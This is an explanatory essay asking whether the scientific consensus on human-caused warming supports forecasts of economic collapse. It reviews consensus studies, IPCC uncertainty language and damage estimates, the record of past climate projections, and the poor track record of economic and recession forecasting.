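# Can economic collapse be forecast from the climate science consensus?

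## What does the climate science consensus say, and what would a collapse forecast add?

Climate change usually means the warming of the Earth's surface since the nineteenth century and the accompanying shifts in rainfall, ice, sea level and extreme weather. The main cause is greenhouse gases from human activity, above all carbon dioxide from burning coal, oil and gas. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body, reviews published research on the subject through three working groups. Working Group I covers the physical science, Working Group II the effects on nature and people, and Working Group III ways to cut emissions. *Climate Change 2021*, Working Group I's summary for the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report, put global surface temperature in 2011–2020 at 1.09°C above its 1850–1900 average (Allan, Arias and colleagues, 2021).

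Almost all climate scientists accept that the planet is warming and that human emissions are the main cause. This consensus does not by itself support a confident forecast that warming will bring down the world economy, or organised society, within this century, though people sometimes cite it for that claim. Such a forecast also requires premises about emissions, regional weather, production and politics, each supported by its own evidence. A forecast that the damage will be trivial requires the same kinds of premises and evidence.

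### What the consensus studies measured

*Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature* (Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues, 2013) made 97% the best-known number in the public debate. Volunteers from the website Skeptical Science collected 11,944 abstracts of papers from 1991 to 2011 that matched a search for "global warming" or "global climate change". Two raters read each abstract without seeing its authors or journal, and scored whether it endorsed the view that humans are causing global warming. Most abstracts (66.4%) took no position, while 32.6% endorsed human causation, 0.7% rejected it and 0.3% treated the cause as uncertain. The 97% figure is the share of endorsements among the abstracts that took a position (97.1%). The team also asked authors to rate their own full papers. Only 14% replied, but they rated 2,142 papers, and 97.2% of those that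 took a position endorsed human causation.

The method has weak points. Cook and colleagues acknowledge that the raters themselves accepted the consensus, and on the first pass the raters disagreed on a third of the endorsement scores. The economist Richard Tol objected to the procedure in *Comment on ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’* (2016), saying that the team had not tested for systematic differences between raters and had left many abstracts unaccounted for. He allowed that resolving these issues would establish the paper as "our best estimate of the consensus".

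Later work produced much the same result. Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021), in *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change*, widened the search terms, found 88,125 papers added between 2012 and November 2020, and rated a random 3,000 of them. They set aside 282 as "not climate-related". Of the remaining 2,718, four were sceptical of human causation, which gives 99.85% agreement if papers that take no position are counted as agreeing. Excluding those papers, as Cook did, gives 99.53%. To look for dissent, they also used software to pick out the 1,000 papers in the whole collection whose wording most resembled that of known sceptical papers, and found that 28 were sceptical.

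*Consensus revisited* (Myers, Doran and colleagues, 2021) surveyed scientists instead of papers. The survey went to 10,929 geoscience academics, and 2,780 replied. Agreement that the Earth is getting warmer mostly because of human activity ranged from 91% to 100%, depending on how expertise was defined, and generally rose with expertise. Among the 153 respondents independently confirmed as climate experts, it was 98.7%.

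All of this evidence concerns the cause of warming. None of these projects measured agreement about how much damage it will do. The seven-level scale that Cook devised and Lynas reused runs from an explicit statement that humans are the primary cause of recent warming to an explicit statement that they account for less than half of it, and no level concerns damage. Lynas and colleagues report that 1,221 of the 3,000 abstracts dealt with the impacts of climate change, and that 915 of those took no position on its cause. They reasonably count the silence as assent, since a researcher who doubted the cause would probably have said so somewhere. But a paper that projects a 1% loss of world income and a paper that projects a 30% loss get the same score. Social science was mostly classed as "not climate-related". Myers's survey has the same limit, because a geochemist's agreement that humans are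 warming the planet is not evidence about harvests or government debt in 2080.

### How the IPCC grades its findings

The IPCC grades its statements about economic damage with the same vocabulary it uses for physics, so the two can be compared. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) set out the two scales and the rules for using them, and the Sixth Assessment kept the same scales.

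Confidence is a judgement about how well founded a finding is. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then use both ratings to choose one of five confidence grades from "very low" to "very high". The grades are not probabilities, so "high confidence" does not mean, for example, an 80% chance.

Each likelihood term stands for a range of probabilities. A "likely" outcome has a probability of at least 66%, a "very likely" one at least 90% and a "virtually certain" one at least 99%. The negative terms mirror these, so "unlikely" means a probability of 33% or less, "very unlikely" 10% or less and "exceptionally unlikely" 1% or less. "About as likely as not" covers the middle, from 33% to 66%. Authors should use these terms only when their confidence in the likelihood is high or very high. When the evidence is overwhelming, they may state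 a finding as fact, without qualifiers.

Mastrandrea and colleagues rank the possible cases by how much authors know about a quantity. In the lowest case, authors can barely measure or explain it. In the next, they know its direction but not its size. In the higher cases they can give an order of magnitude, then a range, then a probability, and finally a full probability distribution.

Allan and colleagues call it "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. Their best estimate is that humans caused 1.07°C of warming between 1850–1900 and 2010–2019, with a likely range of 0.8°C to 1.3°C. "Likely" here refers to an assessed probability.

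### What the IPCC has concluded about global economic damage

The IPCC makes the corresponding statement on the economy in paragraph B.4.6 of Working Group II's 2022 *Summary for Policymakers*. It states with high confidence that estimates of total economic damage generally rise non-linearly with warming. It also states with high confidence that the estimates vary too widely, and rest on methods too hard to compare, to permit "identification of a robust range". Some newer estimates exceed those in the IPCC's previous report, and it concludes from this, with low confidence, that the damage could be higher than earlier work suggested.

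Each grade is easy to misread. The IPCC has high confidence that it cannot give a range. "Non-linearly" is weaker than it sounds, because a footnote explains that some estimates accelerate with warming while others flatten out. The IPCC has low confidence in higher damage because, according to another footnote, the estimates are not comparable or robust enough to support that conclusion, so the grade does not mean that higher damage is improbable.

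The longer treatment in the IPCC's *Cross-Chapter Boxes and Cross-Working Group Boxes* shows how widely the estimates differ. They spread further apart as the assumed warming rises, but they already cover a large span at about 1°C, which the world has already reached. Differences of method account for much of the spread. The direction of damage is less disputed. The IPCC has high confidence that economic damage will be lower at 1.5°C of warming than at 3°C or more, though it also finds that some regions could gain from low levels of warming. This puts global economic damage about one rung from the bottom of the ladder, with a fairly clear direction at higher temperatures but an uncertain size.

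In its 2014 report, the IPCC estimated that a further warming of about 2°C would cost between 0.2 and 2.0% of world income a year, according to a passage quoted by Ward (2022), of the Grantham Research Institute at the London School of Economics. The range covered one standard deviation either side of the mean of the estimates, so it was not an outer limit. The IPCC called the estimates incomplete and graded them "medium evidence, medium agreement". It warned that many of them left out catastrophic changes and tipping points, the thresholds past which part of the climate system changes abruptly or cannot readily return. It added that losses were more likely to lie above the range than below it.

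Ward thinks that the 2014 figures were too low and that the IPCC was right to stop quoting such numbers, though it did so late. Ward says that the 2014 passage relied on flawed work by Tol, one of the two coordinating lead authors of the chapter behind it, and that opponents of climate policy then repeated the numbers without the caveats. Ward concludes that policymakers should be sceptical of current estimates, especially those that such opponents promote.

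The IPCC's text does not justify the "especially". If the literature permits no robust range, it supports neither a confident 1% nor a confident 40%. The IPCC goes further on the social cost of carbon, an estimate of the harm done by one extra tonne of carbon dioxide, and describes it as unsettled whether past figures were too high or too low. Ward may still be right that the old numbers were too low, and there are good reasons to suspect it, including the missing tipping points. But that argument is about particular omissions, and the consensus on the cause of warming is not evidence for it.

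### Lost output is not the same as collapse

Most of these estimates concern gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of what an economy produces in a year. When economists report that warming will cost 20% of GDP, they usually mean a loss against baseline, in which the economy is 20% smaller than it would have been without further warming, not 20% smaller than it is today. The IPCC also defines the losses in its comparison relative to GDP without additional climate change.

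A worked example shows how much hangs on this. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the world economy would grow by 2% a year for 75 years if the climate stayed as it is. It would end up 4.4 times its present size. A 20% loss against that baseline leaves it 3.5 times its present size, and average growth over the period drops from 2% to about 1.7% a year. This is an enormous amount of forgone income, and it is also nothing that most people would call a collapse. In general, if baseline growth is *g* a year for *T* years, output ends below today's level only if the loss exceeds

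1 − 1/(1 + *g*)^*T*

If the economy would otherwise grow 2% a year for 75 years, climate damage would have to cut output by about 77% relative to that baseline to bring it down to today's level. With 1% growth the threshold is about 53%, and with no growth any loss would put output below today's level. A forecast of economic collapse is therefore partly a forecast of growth without climate damage, which climate science does not provide.

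The arithmetic can also be falsely reassuring. It compares two end points and doesn't show crashes between them. World GDP is also a total, and the IPCC observes that the losses of poor countries and households count for less in it than they do in human welfare. The IPCC has medium confidence that sea level rise is an existential threat to some small islands, and a small island state could become uninhabitable with almost no effect on world GDP.

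Collapse can be defined as a large, rapid and lasting loss of economic output or social order, but a forecast of it can be tested only if each of those adjectives is given a number. The definition excludes a slump that removes a quarter of output but reverses within five years, because the loss doesn't last, and a decline spread over two centuries, because it isn't rapid. People may also use the word for anything from the failure of a few fragile states to the end of industrial society everywhere, and evidence for the milder event is not evidence for the more extreme one. Almost any bad decade could seem to confirm a prediction of collapse that doesn't specify which event is meant, how large it would be and by when it would happen.

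### The links between warming and collapse

Spelled out, the route from the consensus to a collapse runs through five claims:

1. The world will emit greenhouse gases along some particular path.
2. Those emissions will warm the planet by a particular amount.
3. That warming will bring heat, drought, flood or sea level rise of a given severity to the places where people live and work.
4. Those local impacts will reduce output by a given amount, after people have adapted as far as they can.
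5. The lost output and the impacts themselves will break institutions that have survived other shocks.

Mastrandrea and colleagues say that when one finding is conditional on another, authors should evaluate and report the certainty of each separately. High confidence that emissions cause warming therefore does not carry over to the claim about institutions. (How the probabilities combine along the chain is a separate problem.) They also ask authors to describe the tails of a distribution, since an improbable outcome can matter a great deal if it is large or irreversible. A government can sensibly cut emissions to avoid a disaster that nobody can forecast, much as a household insures against a fire it does not expect. A confident forecast needs stronger evidence than the case for caution, which requires only a risk worth avoiding.

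The consensus bears most directly on how much warming a given emissions path would cause, and anyone can check the record of physical projections for this step. It does not cover which path emissions will take. Climate scientists mostly issue projections, which state what would follow if emissions took a given path. The paths come from scenarios, which Jones and Young, in a guide to the IPCC's reports, define as plausible descriptions of how the future may develop. A forecast states what will happen, or how likely it is. Turning a projection into a forecast therefore requires estimating how probable the emissions path is, which depends on economic growth, technology and policy. The IPCC does not assign probabilities to the social and economic assumptions behind its main scenarios. It describes itself as neutral about those assumptions and notes that the scenarios do not cover every possibility.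 Forecasts of collapse also face a circularity problem, because an economy that broke down in 2050 would probably not produce the emissions that a high-warming scenario assumes for 2090.

Human circumstances matter more in the later steps from emissions to harm. The IPCC has high confidence that climate risks up to 2040 depend more on changes in people's exposure and vulnerability than on which emissions scenario the world follows. For example, the same storm does much less harm in a city with sea walls than in one without.

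The graded findings closest to social breakdown concern violent conflict, which is only one form a breakdown could take. The IPCC has high confidence that climate's influence on conflict is "relatively weak" compared with socioeconomic factors. It has medium confidence that extreme weather, especially drought, will increasingly affect violent conflict within states at higher levels of warming.

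## How well have physical climate projections matched what happened?

The best-tested claim in the argument linking emissions to collapse is that a given path of emissions will warm the planet by a given amount. Scientists have published such projections since 1970, so the early ones can now be compared with measured temperatures.

### Why climate is easier to project than weather

Scientists can project the global temperature of the 2060s without being able to forecast next month's weather. Weather depends on the exact state of the atmosphere at the start, and small errors in measuring that state grow until, after about two weeks, a forecast is little better than the seasonal average. A climate projection gives an average over the whole globe and many years. Most of the weather cancels out in that average, which depends on how much energy the planet gains and loses. Similarly, people can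 be sure that July in Paris will be warmer than January because the city gets more sunlight in July.

The Earth gains energy from sunlight and loses it by radiating heat to space. Energy is conserved, so any surplus has to warm something, and about nine-tenths of it warms the ocean. (Nothing comparable constrains the output of an economy.) Greenhouse gases create a surplus by holding back some of the outgoing heat. The resulting change in the energy balance is the forcing, in watts per square metre. Scientists calculate it from the measured concentration of each gas and from how strongly the gas absorbs infrared radiation. A warmer planet then radiates more heat, which gradually closes the gap. In its simplest form,

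*N* = *F* − *λ*Δ*T*

where *N* is the energy surplus, *F* the forcing, Δ*T* the warming so far and *λ* the extra heat lost to space for each degree of warming. Warming stops when *N* reaches zero, at Δ*T* = *F*/*λ*.

Carbon dioxide's forcing rises with the logarithm of its concentration, because the gas already blocks most of the heat at the wavelengths it absorbs best. Each doubling adds about 3.7 watts per square metre, whatever the starting level. This gives a convenient approximation:

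eventual warming ≈ *S* × log₂(*C*/*C*₀)

Here *C* is the concentration of carbon dioxide, *C*₀ is its pre-industrial level and *S* is the climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from one doubling of the concentration. The air held about 280 parts per million before industrialisation and about 426 in 2025. Log₂(426/280) is about 0.605, so the forcing from carbon dioxide has reached about 60% of what a doubling would produce.

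| Climate sensitivity | Eventual warming at 426 parts per million |
|---|---|
| 2.5°C | 1.5°C |
| 3°C | 1.8°C |
| 4°C | 2.4°C |

Actual warming in 2025 was about 1.4°C. This is not directly comparable with the formula's figure for eventual warming, because the ocean takes centuries to respond fully to the forcing, the formula omits warming from methane and other gases, and aerosols (fine particles, largely from burning fuel) reflect sunlight and offset part of the warming. The formula's figure also assumes that the CO2 concentration stays at 426 ppm indefinitely. If emissions stopped, the concentration would fall, and studies find that warming would roughly level off.

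### Scoring the old projections

In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues searched for papers from before the early 1990s that projected both global temperature and the carbon dioxide behind it. They found 11 papers containing 14 projections, and added the main projections from the first three IPCC reports for a total of 17. One was by the economist William Nordhaus, whose later model DICE is the best-known attempt to model climate and the economy together. The team compared each projection with five temperature records, from the year of publication until 2017 or the end of the projection. Starting at publication matters because modellers can adjust a model to fit past temperatures, but not temperatures that haven't been measured yet.

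A projection can go wrong through bad physics or through bad guesses about emissions. Hausfather and colleagues separated these by running two tests. One compared projected and observed warming over time. The other compared how much warming came with each unit of forcing:

implied response = *F*₂ₓ × Δ*T*/Δ*F*

where *F*₂ₓ is the 3.7 watts per square metre from a doubling, and Δ*T* and Δ*F* are the changes in temperature and in human-caused forcing. If a modeller assumed too much methane but had the physics right, both Δ*T* and Δ*F* would be too large and their ratio would still match observations. The team counted a projection as consistent when the 95% confidence interval for its difference from observations included zero.

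On warming over time, 10 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. Four showed too much warming and three too little. On the response to forcing, 14 were consistent. The team also gave each projection a skill score, in which 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than assuming no change in temperature. The average was 0.69 on both tests. A selection shows how much individual projections varied:

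| Projection | Years scored | Skill on warming | Skill on response to forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 1971–2000 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Broecker, 1975 | 1975–2010 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Nordhaus, 1977 | 1977–2017 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Hansen and colleagues, 1988, Scenario B | 1988–2017 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| IPCC, 1990 | 1990–2017 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Manabe and Stouffer, 1993 | 1993–2017 | 0.71 | 0.87 |

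The 1988 projection by the NASA climate scientist James Hansen is the most disputed, because it featured in testimony to the US Congress. Scenario B, which Hansen's team thought the most plausible of its three, overstated later warming by about 54%. Much of the error came from assuming too much methane and too many halocarbons, a family of industrial gases. Forcing in the scenario grew 27% faster than the central estimate of actual forcing, which leaves roughly a fifth too much warming per unit of forcing (1.54/1.27 ≈ 1.2). The projection still passes the second test because estimates of the actual forcing are uncertain, so passing means it is consistent with observations, not that it was accurate.

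Some of the successes were also partly luck. Several models from the 1970s left out the ocean's slow uptake of heat, which made them respond too strongly, and every gas except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too weak. These errors partly cancelled out. It was also easier for projections to beat an assumption of no change in the 1990s, when the warming trend was already visible, than in the early 1970s, when many people thought the world had been cooling for decades.

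Even so, this is a good record for simple models, and Hausfather and colleagues found no systematic tendency to overstate or understate warming. The score of 14 out of 17 corrects for emissions, which is fair when judging the physics. But anyone forecasting the economy in 2080 has to guess the emissions too, so the uncorrected score of 10 out of 17 is more relevant when the record is cited to support such a forecast.

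### Early projections of sea level

Satellites have measured global sea level since the early 1990s, long enough to check the projections in the IPCC's second report, published in 1996. Torbjörn Törnqvist and a colleague at Tulane University made that comparison, which the university announced in *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* (Plaisance, 2025). The IPCC's most likely value for the period was a rise of 8 centimetres, according to heise online's *Climate change*, and the satellites recorded 9. The IPCC underestimated the contribution from melting ice sheets by 2 centimetres, so its estimates of the other contributions must have been about 1 centimetre too high in total. The projection was weakest on the ice sheets, which hold enough water to matter far more in future.

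Later sea-level projections also did well at the regional scale. In *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations*, Camargo compared the IPCC's projections from 2007 onwards with satellite data up to 2022. After most natural variability was removed, observations fell within the 90% confidence interval over 96% of the ocean's area. Intervals of the right width should have missed about 10% of the area, so these may have been slightly too wide, though results from neighbouring areas are not independent.

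### Has recent warming outpaced the models?

Hausfather's scoring stopped at 2017, and the years since have been unusually warm. El Niño, a recurring warming of the tropical Pacific, can raise global temperature for a year or so, which makes it hard to tell whether warming has sped up. Foster and Rahmstorf, in *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly* (2026), estimated the effects of El Niño, volcanic eruptions and the solar cycle and subtracted them from five temperature records. The adjusted records show an acceleration with more than 98% confidence. When they fitted a model with a single change of slope, the change fell in 2013 or 2014, with warming of 0.34 to 0.42°C per decade afterwards, compared with about 0.2°C in earlier decades. In the unadjusted records, neither of their statistical tests shows an acceleration at the usual 95% confidence level.

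The result depends on the subtraction, and Lenssen (2026), in *How robust is our accelerometer?*, notes that the tests do not account for uncertainty in that step, though he considers the methods otherwise generally sound. Carbon dioxide has risen roughly exponentially and its effect is logarithmic, so it should by itself cause nearly linear warming, and an acceleration needs some further cause. The leading candidate is cleaner air, since a fall in aerosols removes some of their cooling effect. Foster and Rahmstorf did not test for causes.

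An acceleration does not show that the models failed, because they simulate one too. Lenssen found that the average warming rate in the current generation of models, excluding those with an implausibly strong or weak response, rose from 0.18°C per decade in 2000–2012 to 0.30°C in 2013–2025. Foster and Rahmstorf also say that observations are within the models' range. Headlines presented their projection of crossing 1.5°C by 2030 as a forecast, but Foster replied in a comment under Lenssen's article that they had made no such prediction and had only stated what would follow if the last decade's pace continued.

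Hausfather's own update, The Climate Brink's *Comparing climate models with observations* (2025), covers three generations of models, run around 2004, 2011 and 2020. The oldest almost exactly match the warming since 1970, while the average of the newest warms about 23% too fast. Each generation used historical data up to a few years before its release, so part of that comparison is a fit to the past. Warming since the early 2000s, however, is above the range of the 2004 models and inside the range of the newest ones. The newest group includes several "hot models" with a climate sensitivity above 5°C, which the IPCC discounted in its 2021 projections. Hausfather thinks it is too early to say whether they were right after all. He puts the warming of the past 15 years at about 0.4°C per decade, but attributes only about 0.27°C of that to human activity. The period also began with a cool La Niña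 and ended soon after a warm El Niño.

This caution has a precedent. Between 1998 and 2012, temperatures rose more slowly than the models projected, and critics concluded that the models were too sensitive. Much of that gap later closed, partly because researchers corrected for a change in how ships and buoys measured sea surface temperature and partly because natural variability reversed. The recent gap is larger and in the opposite direction, but 15 years is still a short period.

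Climate models overstate some observed trends and understate others. Spencer, in *Tropical Tropospheric Temperature Trends, 1979-2025*, reports that in all 39 models he examined, the tropical upper air warms faster than balloons, satellites and other data show. Simpson, Shaw and colleagues (2025), in *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations*, accept this mismatch and say it probably results from a mixture of natural variability, errors in the forcing given to the models, biased measurements and excessive sensitivity in some models. They also note that most models understate how fast the planet's energy surplus has grown since 2001. Neither finding alone shows how accurate the models are overall.

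### The range of climate sensitivity

After decades of research, the sensitivity remains uncertain. Allan and colleagues gave a best estimate of 3°C in 2021, with a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C and a very likely range of 2°C to 5°C. A rough calculation with the energy equation shows why the range is so hard to narrow. Total human-caused forcing in 2025 was about 3.1 watts per square metre, the energy surplus over the past decade or so was about 1.1, and warming was about 1.4°C. The planet was therefore losing an extra 2.0 watts per square metre, or about 1.4 for each degree of warming. Dividing 3.7, the forcing from doubled CO2, by that gives a sensitivity of about 2.6°C. But total forcing could plausibly be anywhere from 2.35 to 3.8 watts per square metre, chiefly because nobody knows exactly how much aerosols cool the planet. The same observed warming is therefore compatible with a sensitivity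 of about 4.1°C if forcing is at the low end of that range and about 1.9°C if it is at the high end.

Recent work favours the upper part of the range. Myhre argues in *Constraints on low climate sensitivity models* that the growth of the energy surplus may count against models with low sensitivity. Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates of Future Warming*. They found that natural variability had held temperatures down in 1981–2014, the period whose warming earlier studies had used to judge models. IntelliNews reported this work under the headline *The world is on track to warm 25% more than the official projections say*, which presents a new estimate as a settled forecast. Earlier studies of the observed record gave lower values, near 3°C, and it will take more years of data to decide between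 the higher and lower estimates.

If carbon dioxide reached 700 parts per million, the approximation would give eventual warming of 3.3°C with a sensitivity of 2.5°C, and 5.3°C with a sensitivity of 4°C. This 2°C gap makes any estimate of economic damage uncertain, even before it includes assumptions about the economy.

### Rain, heat and other local conditions

Economic damage comes mostly from local conditions, such as a dry growing season or a storm surge at a particular port, which are harder to project than the global average temperature. Projections of them also take a long time to test. Simpson and colleagues observe that weather forecasters find out within days whether they were right and can improve their models quickly, whereas climate modellers wait years or decades.

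Simpson and colleagues reviewed how well models reproduce observed trends in 27 features of the climate. They graded ten as successes, seven as partial successes (right direction, wrong size), six as discrepancies and four as uncertain. The successes include global temperature, atmospheric moisture and, with some dependence on the measure used, the growing intensity of extreme rain worldwide. Many of the discrepancies are regional:

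- Summer heat extremes in western and central Europe have risen more than most models show.
- Average humidity near the ground in dry regions has not risen, although the models say that it should have.
- Winter winds over the North Atlantic have strengthened since 1951, with effects on European rainfall that the models miss.
- The eastern tropical Pacific has cooled relative to the west, while most models show the reverse. Only one of 495 simulations had a trend as strong as the average observed one.

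Models have also overestimated some changes. In the American Midwest, one of the world's main farming regions, the hottest days have warmed less than most models show, possibly because of natural variability and more intensive cropping. Simpson and colleagues warn that researchers publish mismatches more readily than matches, and that anyone who checks enough regions and variables will find some mismatches by chance. Only about 13% of the world's land has enough rain gauges to meet the World Meteorological Organization's standard for annual monitoring, so many poor countries have few measurements to check rainfall projections against.

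Some of these discrepancies may disappear, as Gavin Schmidt, a climate modeller at NASA, argues on the climate scientists' website RealClimate (2025). He gives the example of Arctic sea ice, which early models made much too stable, while later generations get the trend about right. He adds that the present mismatches may not be resolved as neatly. Even the sea-ice success is open to question, because Simpson and colleagues cite a study of the 2011-era models in which only the simulations that warmed the whole planet too much lost enough ice.

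### Ice sheets and tipping points

Ice sheets are the largest source of uncertainty about sea level. For very high emissions, Allan and colleagues gave a likely rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 compared with 1995–2014, and said that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out. The higher figure depends on processes such as the rapid break-up of ice cliffs in Antarctica. The IPCC has low confidence in projections of these processes, so its chart in *Global mean sea level rise relative to 1900* shows the higher figure as a separate dashed line. Evidence from the distant past suggests that the ice responds strongly to modest warmth. *Already Too Warm for the Ice Sheets* (Stokes and colleagues, 2025) points to the period between about 129,000 and 116,000 years ago, when the world was 0.5 to 1.5°C warmer than before industrialisation and the sea was probably several metres higher. But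 the Earth's orbit was different then, and the evidence is much more useful for estimating how far the sea may eventually rise than how fast.

An ice sheet can have a tipping point because melting lowers its surface into warmer air, which causes more melting. Past some threshold, the ice loss can continue without further warming. The Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm water north, has a different feedback. The water is salty, and when it cools near Greenland it becomes dense enough to sink and draw more water after it. Rain and meltwater make the water less salty, so less of it sinks and the circulation brings less salt from the south, which weakens the circulation further.

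Scientists understand these feedbacks reasonably well, but they are much less certain where the thresholds lie, because that depends on small differences between large flows of heat, ice and fresh water. Continuous measurements of the circulation across the Atlantic began only in 2004, too recently to separate a lasting decline from natural swings with much confidence. In January 2025 Stefan Rahmstorf complained on RealClimate of "media whiplash" over whether the circulation was slowing. The good record of temperature projections doesn't help locate the thresholds, because it tests a fairly smooth response to rising forcing. A model can reproduce that response well even if a threshold is in the wrong place or missing.

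The effects of crossing a threshold can also come long after the crossing itself. An ice sheet that has begun an irreversible retreat may take centuries or millennia to disappear, while a failure of the Atlantic circulation could alter European and tropical weather within decades. Allan and colleagues thought it very likely that the circulation would weaken this century, but had low confidence in the size of the decline. They had medium confidence that it would not collapse abruptly before 2100.

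## Why is the economy harder to forecast than the climate?

Carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation today as it did in 1900, and will do the same in 2100 whatever governments decide. Physicists can measure this absorption in a laboratory and use the result to model the future climate. Economists have few measurements that stay fixed like this. How much coal a steelworks burns per tonne of steel, how much households save and how much grain a heatwave destroys all vary with time and place, and people can change them.

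### Relationships that change

The economist Robert Lucas gave the best-known account of this problem in 1976, now called the Lucas critique. A pattern in past data reflects how people behaved under the policies of the time. If the policies change, people may behave differently, and the pattern can vanish just when a government relies on it. The standard example is inflation and unemployment. In the 1950s and 1960s, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, which suggested that governments could reduce unemployment by tolerating more inflation. But the pattern held partly because workers and firms did not expect much inflation. Once they came to expect it, they built it into wages and prices, and in the 1970s many countries had high inflation and high unemployment together.

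A formula linking heat to harvests has the same weakness. Farmers' losses in past heatwaves depended partly on what they paid for water and whether they had insurance. If a government ended cheap irrigation, the same heat would affect harvests differently. Lucas wanted economists to build models on something more fundamental than past patterns, such as people's preferences and the available technology, but technology changes too. *Energy and socioeconomic system transformation through a decade of IPCC-assessed scenarios* reports that scenarios without climate policy have moved towards lower emissions with each generation, because clean energy became cheaper and modellers came to expect less growth.

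People also adapt to the climate itself. They install air conditioning, sow different crops or move away. The size of this response is hard to estimate, because a farmer who puts up with one bad summer might change crops after ten. *The Effects of Climate and Weather on Economic Output* (2025) compares the short-run and longer-run effects of temperature on regional output to find how much of the harm fades. The longer-run estimates are so imprecise that the range for 2100 includes a 22% gain in output per person, when regions are weighted by population. This shows how weakly the data constrain long-run adaptation, and is no reason to expect a gain. Adaptation also takes money and competent government. *Adaptation constraints in scenarios of socio-economic development* tracks it through income per person, governance, education and gender inequality, so anyone forecasting climate damage in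 a poor country also has to forecast how that country will develop.

An economic forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. Depositors who read that their bank will fail may withdraw their money and make it fail. A government that believes a forecast of recession may cut taxes and prevent it, making the forecaster look wrong even if the reasoning was sound. Investors who expected floods to ruin a port by 2060 would build elsewhere, so the port would start to decline now but suffer less flood damage in 2060. This makes old forecasts of disaster hard to judge. If the disaster never happened, the forecast may have been wrong or may have led people to prevent it, and forecasters have an incentive to favor the second explanation.

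There is also only one world economy, so nobody can rerun the twentieth century on a cooler planet and compare the output. Climate scientists have only one Earth too, but they can test parts of their models separately, for instance against laboratory measurements or the cooling after a volcanic eruption. Economists' nearest substitute is to compare countries. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Predicting When the Economy Will Turn* notes that one country's recent history contains too few recessions for reliable statistics, and describes a study that pooled 63 countries instead.

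Pooling data from many countries adds less information than it would if their economies were independent, because countries trade with each other and share booms and crises. Müller, Stock and Watson (2019), in *An Econometric Model of International Long-Run Growth Dynamics*, modelled income per person in 113 countries from 1900 to 2017. They put the average correlation between two countries' income changes over 50 years at 0.59. Their 118 years of data also contain only two 50-year periods that don't overlap.

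Finally, many people make long-range economic forecasts, but hardly anyone scores them. Lunsford and West note that the US Social Security Administration projects several economic variables 75 years ahead. Coefficient Giving, a charitable funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, reviewed old long-range forecasts and found that imprecise wording often made them difficult to assess. A 1975 forecast said that a satellite system would relay data "at gigabit rates" by 2000, without giving a number. A 1980 forecast predicted that world population would rise from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.15 billion, so whether the forecast was right depends on whether it had to be exact or only within 5%. Even a precise forecast can become impossible to check if a government stops collecting the statistic.

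### Where the contrast is weaker

Some economic quantities are remarkably steady. Average income per person in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, rose ninefold between 1900 and 2017, through two world wars and the Great Depression. Müller and colleagues estimate that the underlying growth rate was about 1.9% a year. Their estimate drifts over the century, but a constant 1.9% stays inside its 67% range at every date. Countries' positions relative to each other also change slowly. If they went on moving up and down as they did between 1960 and 2017, a country in the poorest quarter would have a better than 75% chance of being in the bottom half after 280 years. (This extrapolates a very long way from a comparison of two 29-year periods.)

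The atmospheric scientist Timothy Garrett goes further and treats the whole economy as a physical system. Garrett (2016) reports in *Long-run evolution of the global economy* that a model started with data from the 1950s reproduced the growth of world production and energy use between 2000 and 2010 with a skill score above 90%, where zero means no better than assuming that existing trends continue. The score is impressive, but it covers only one decade, and Garrett already knew the outcome. Garrett attributes part of the success to a burst of fossil fuel discoveries in the mid-twentieth century, and says that the coming century may be harder to forecast because the effect of those discoveries has nearly ended.

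Climate projections, for their part, have an economic forecast inside them. Energy researchers split carbon dioxide emissions into four factors, in a formula called the Kaya identity:

emissions = population × GDP per person × energy per unit of GDP × CO₂ per unit of energy

None of the four is a physical constant. Climate scientists can correct for wrong emissions assumptions when they score a projection, as Hausfather's team did. Economists can make conditional statements too, but these depend on the kind of relationship Lucas warned about.

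### Recessions

Economists' short-range forecasts have the most complete track record. In *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, An, Jalles and Loungani (2018) checked growth forecasts for 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. They used the average of the private forecasts that the firm Consensus Economics collects each month, and counted any year in which output fell as a recession. Recessions made up 153 of the 1,306 country-years, or about 12%.

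| Date of forecast | Recessions missed (of 153) | False alarms (of 1,153 other years) | Average overestimate of growth in recession years |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 148 | 8 | 5.85 percentage points |
| October of the year before | 139 | 18 | 4.82 points |
| April of the same year | 69 | 27 | 2.01 points |
| October of the same year | 35 | 33 | 0.41 points |

In 1,150 of the 1,306 cases, forecasters correctly predicted in April of the year before whether output would fall. Always predicting "no recession" would have been right in 1,153. Forecasts fell as a recession approached, but too slowly. Even in October of the recession year, the average forecast was still for growth in 35 of the 153 recessions.

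The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which has far more access to governments, did almost exactly as badly and missed 147 recessions in the first April. Excluding recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis made little difference. Forecasters also missed booms, with forecasts about 1.5 percentage points too low even in December of a boom year, so the problem was not simply optimism. An and colleagues take this as some evidence that forecasters lack information, or models that can produce large swings, rather than that they lack the incentive to give bad news.

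Morningstar's *Can Economists Help Investors Avoid Recessions?* found that US forecasters' recession calls matched eight real recessions, but most of the calls came after the downturn had begun. The forecasters also raised false alarms in 1988 and 2022. The model of the US economy in *Economic World Model* (2026) tracks the levels of consumption and public debt much better than an older benchmark, but it does slightly worse on their year-to-year growth and still has difficulty with abrupt turning points.

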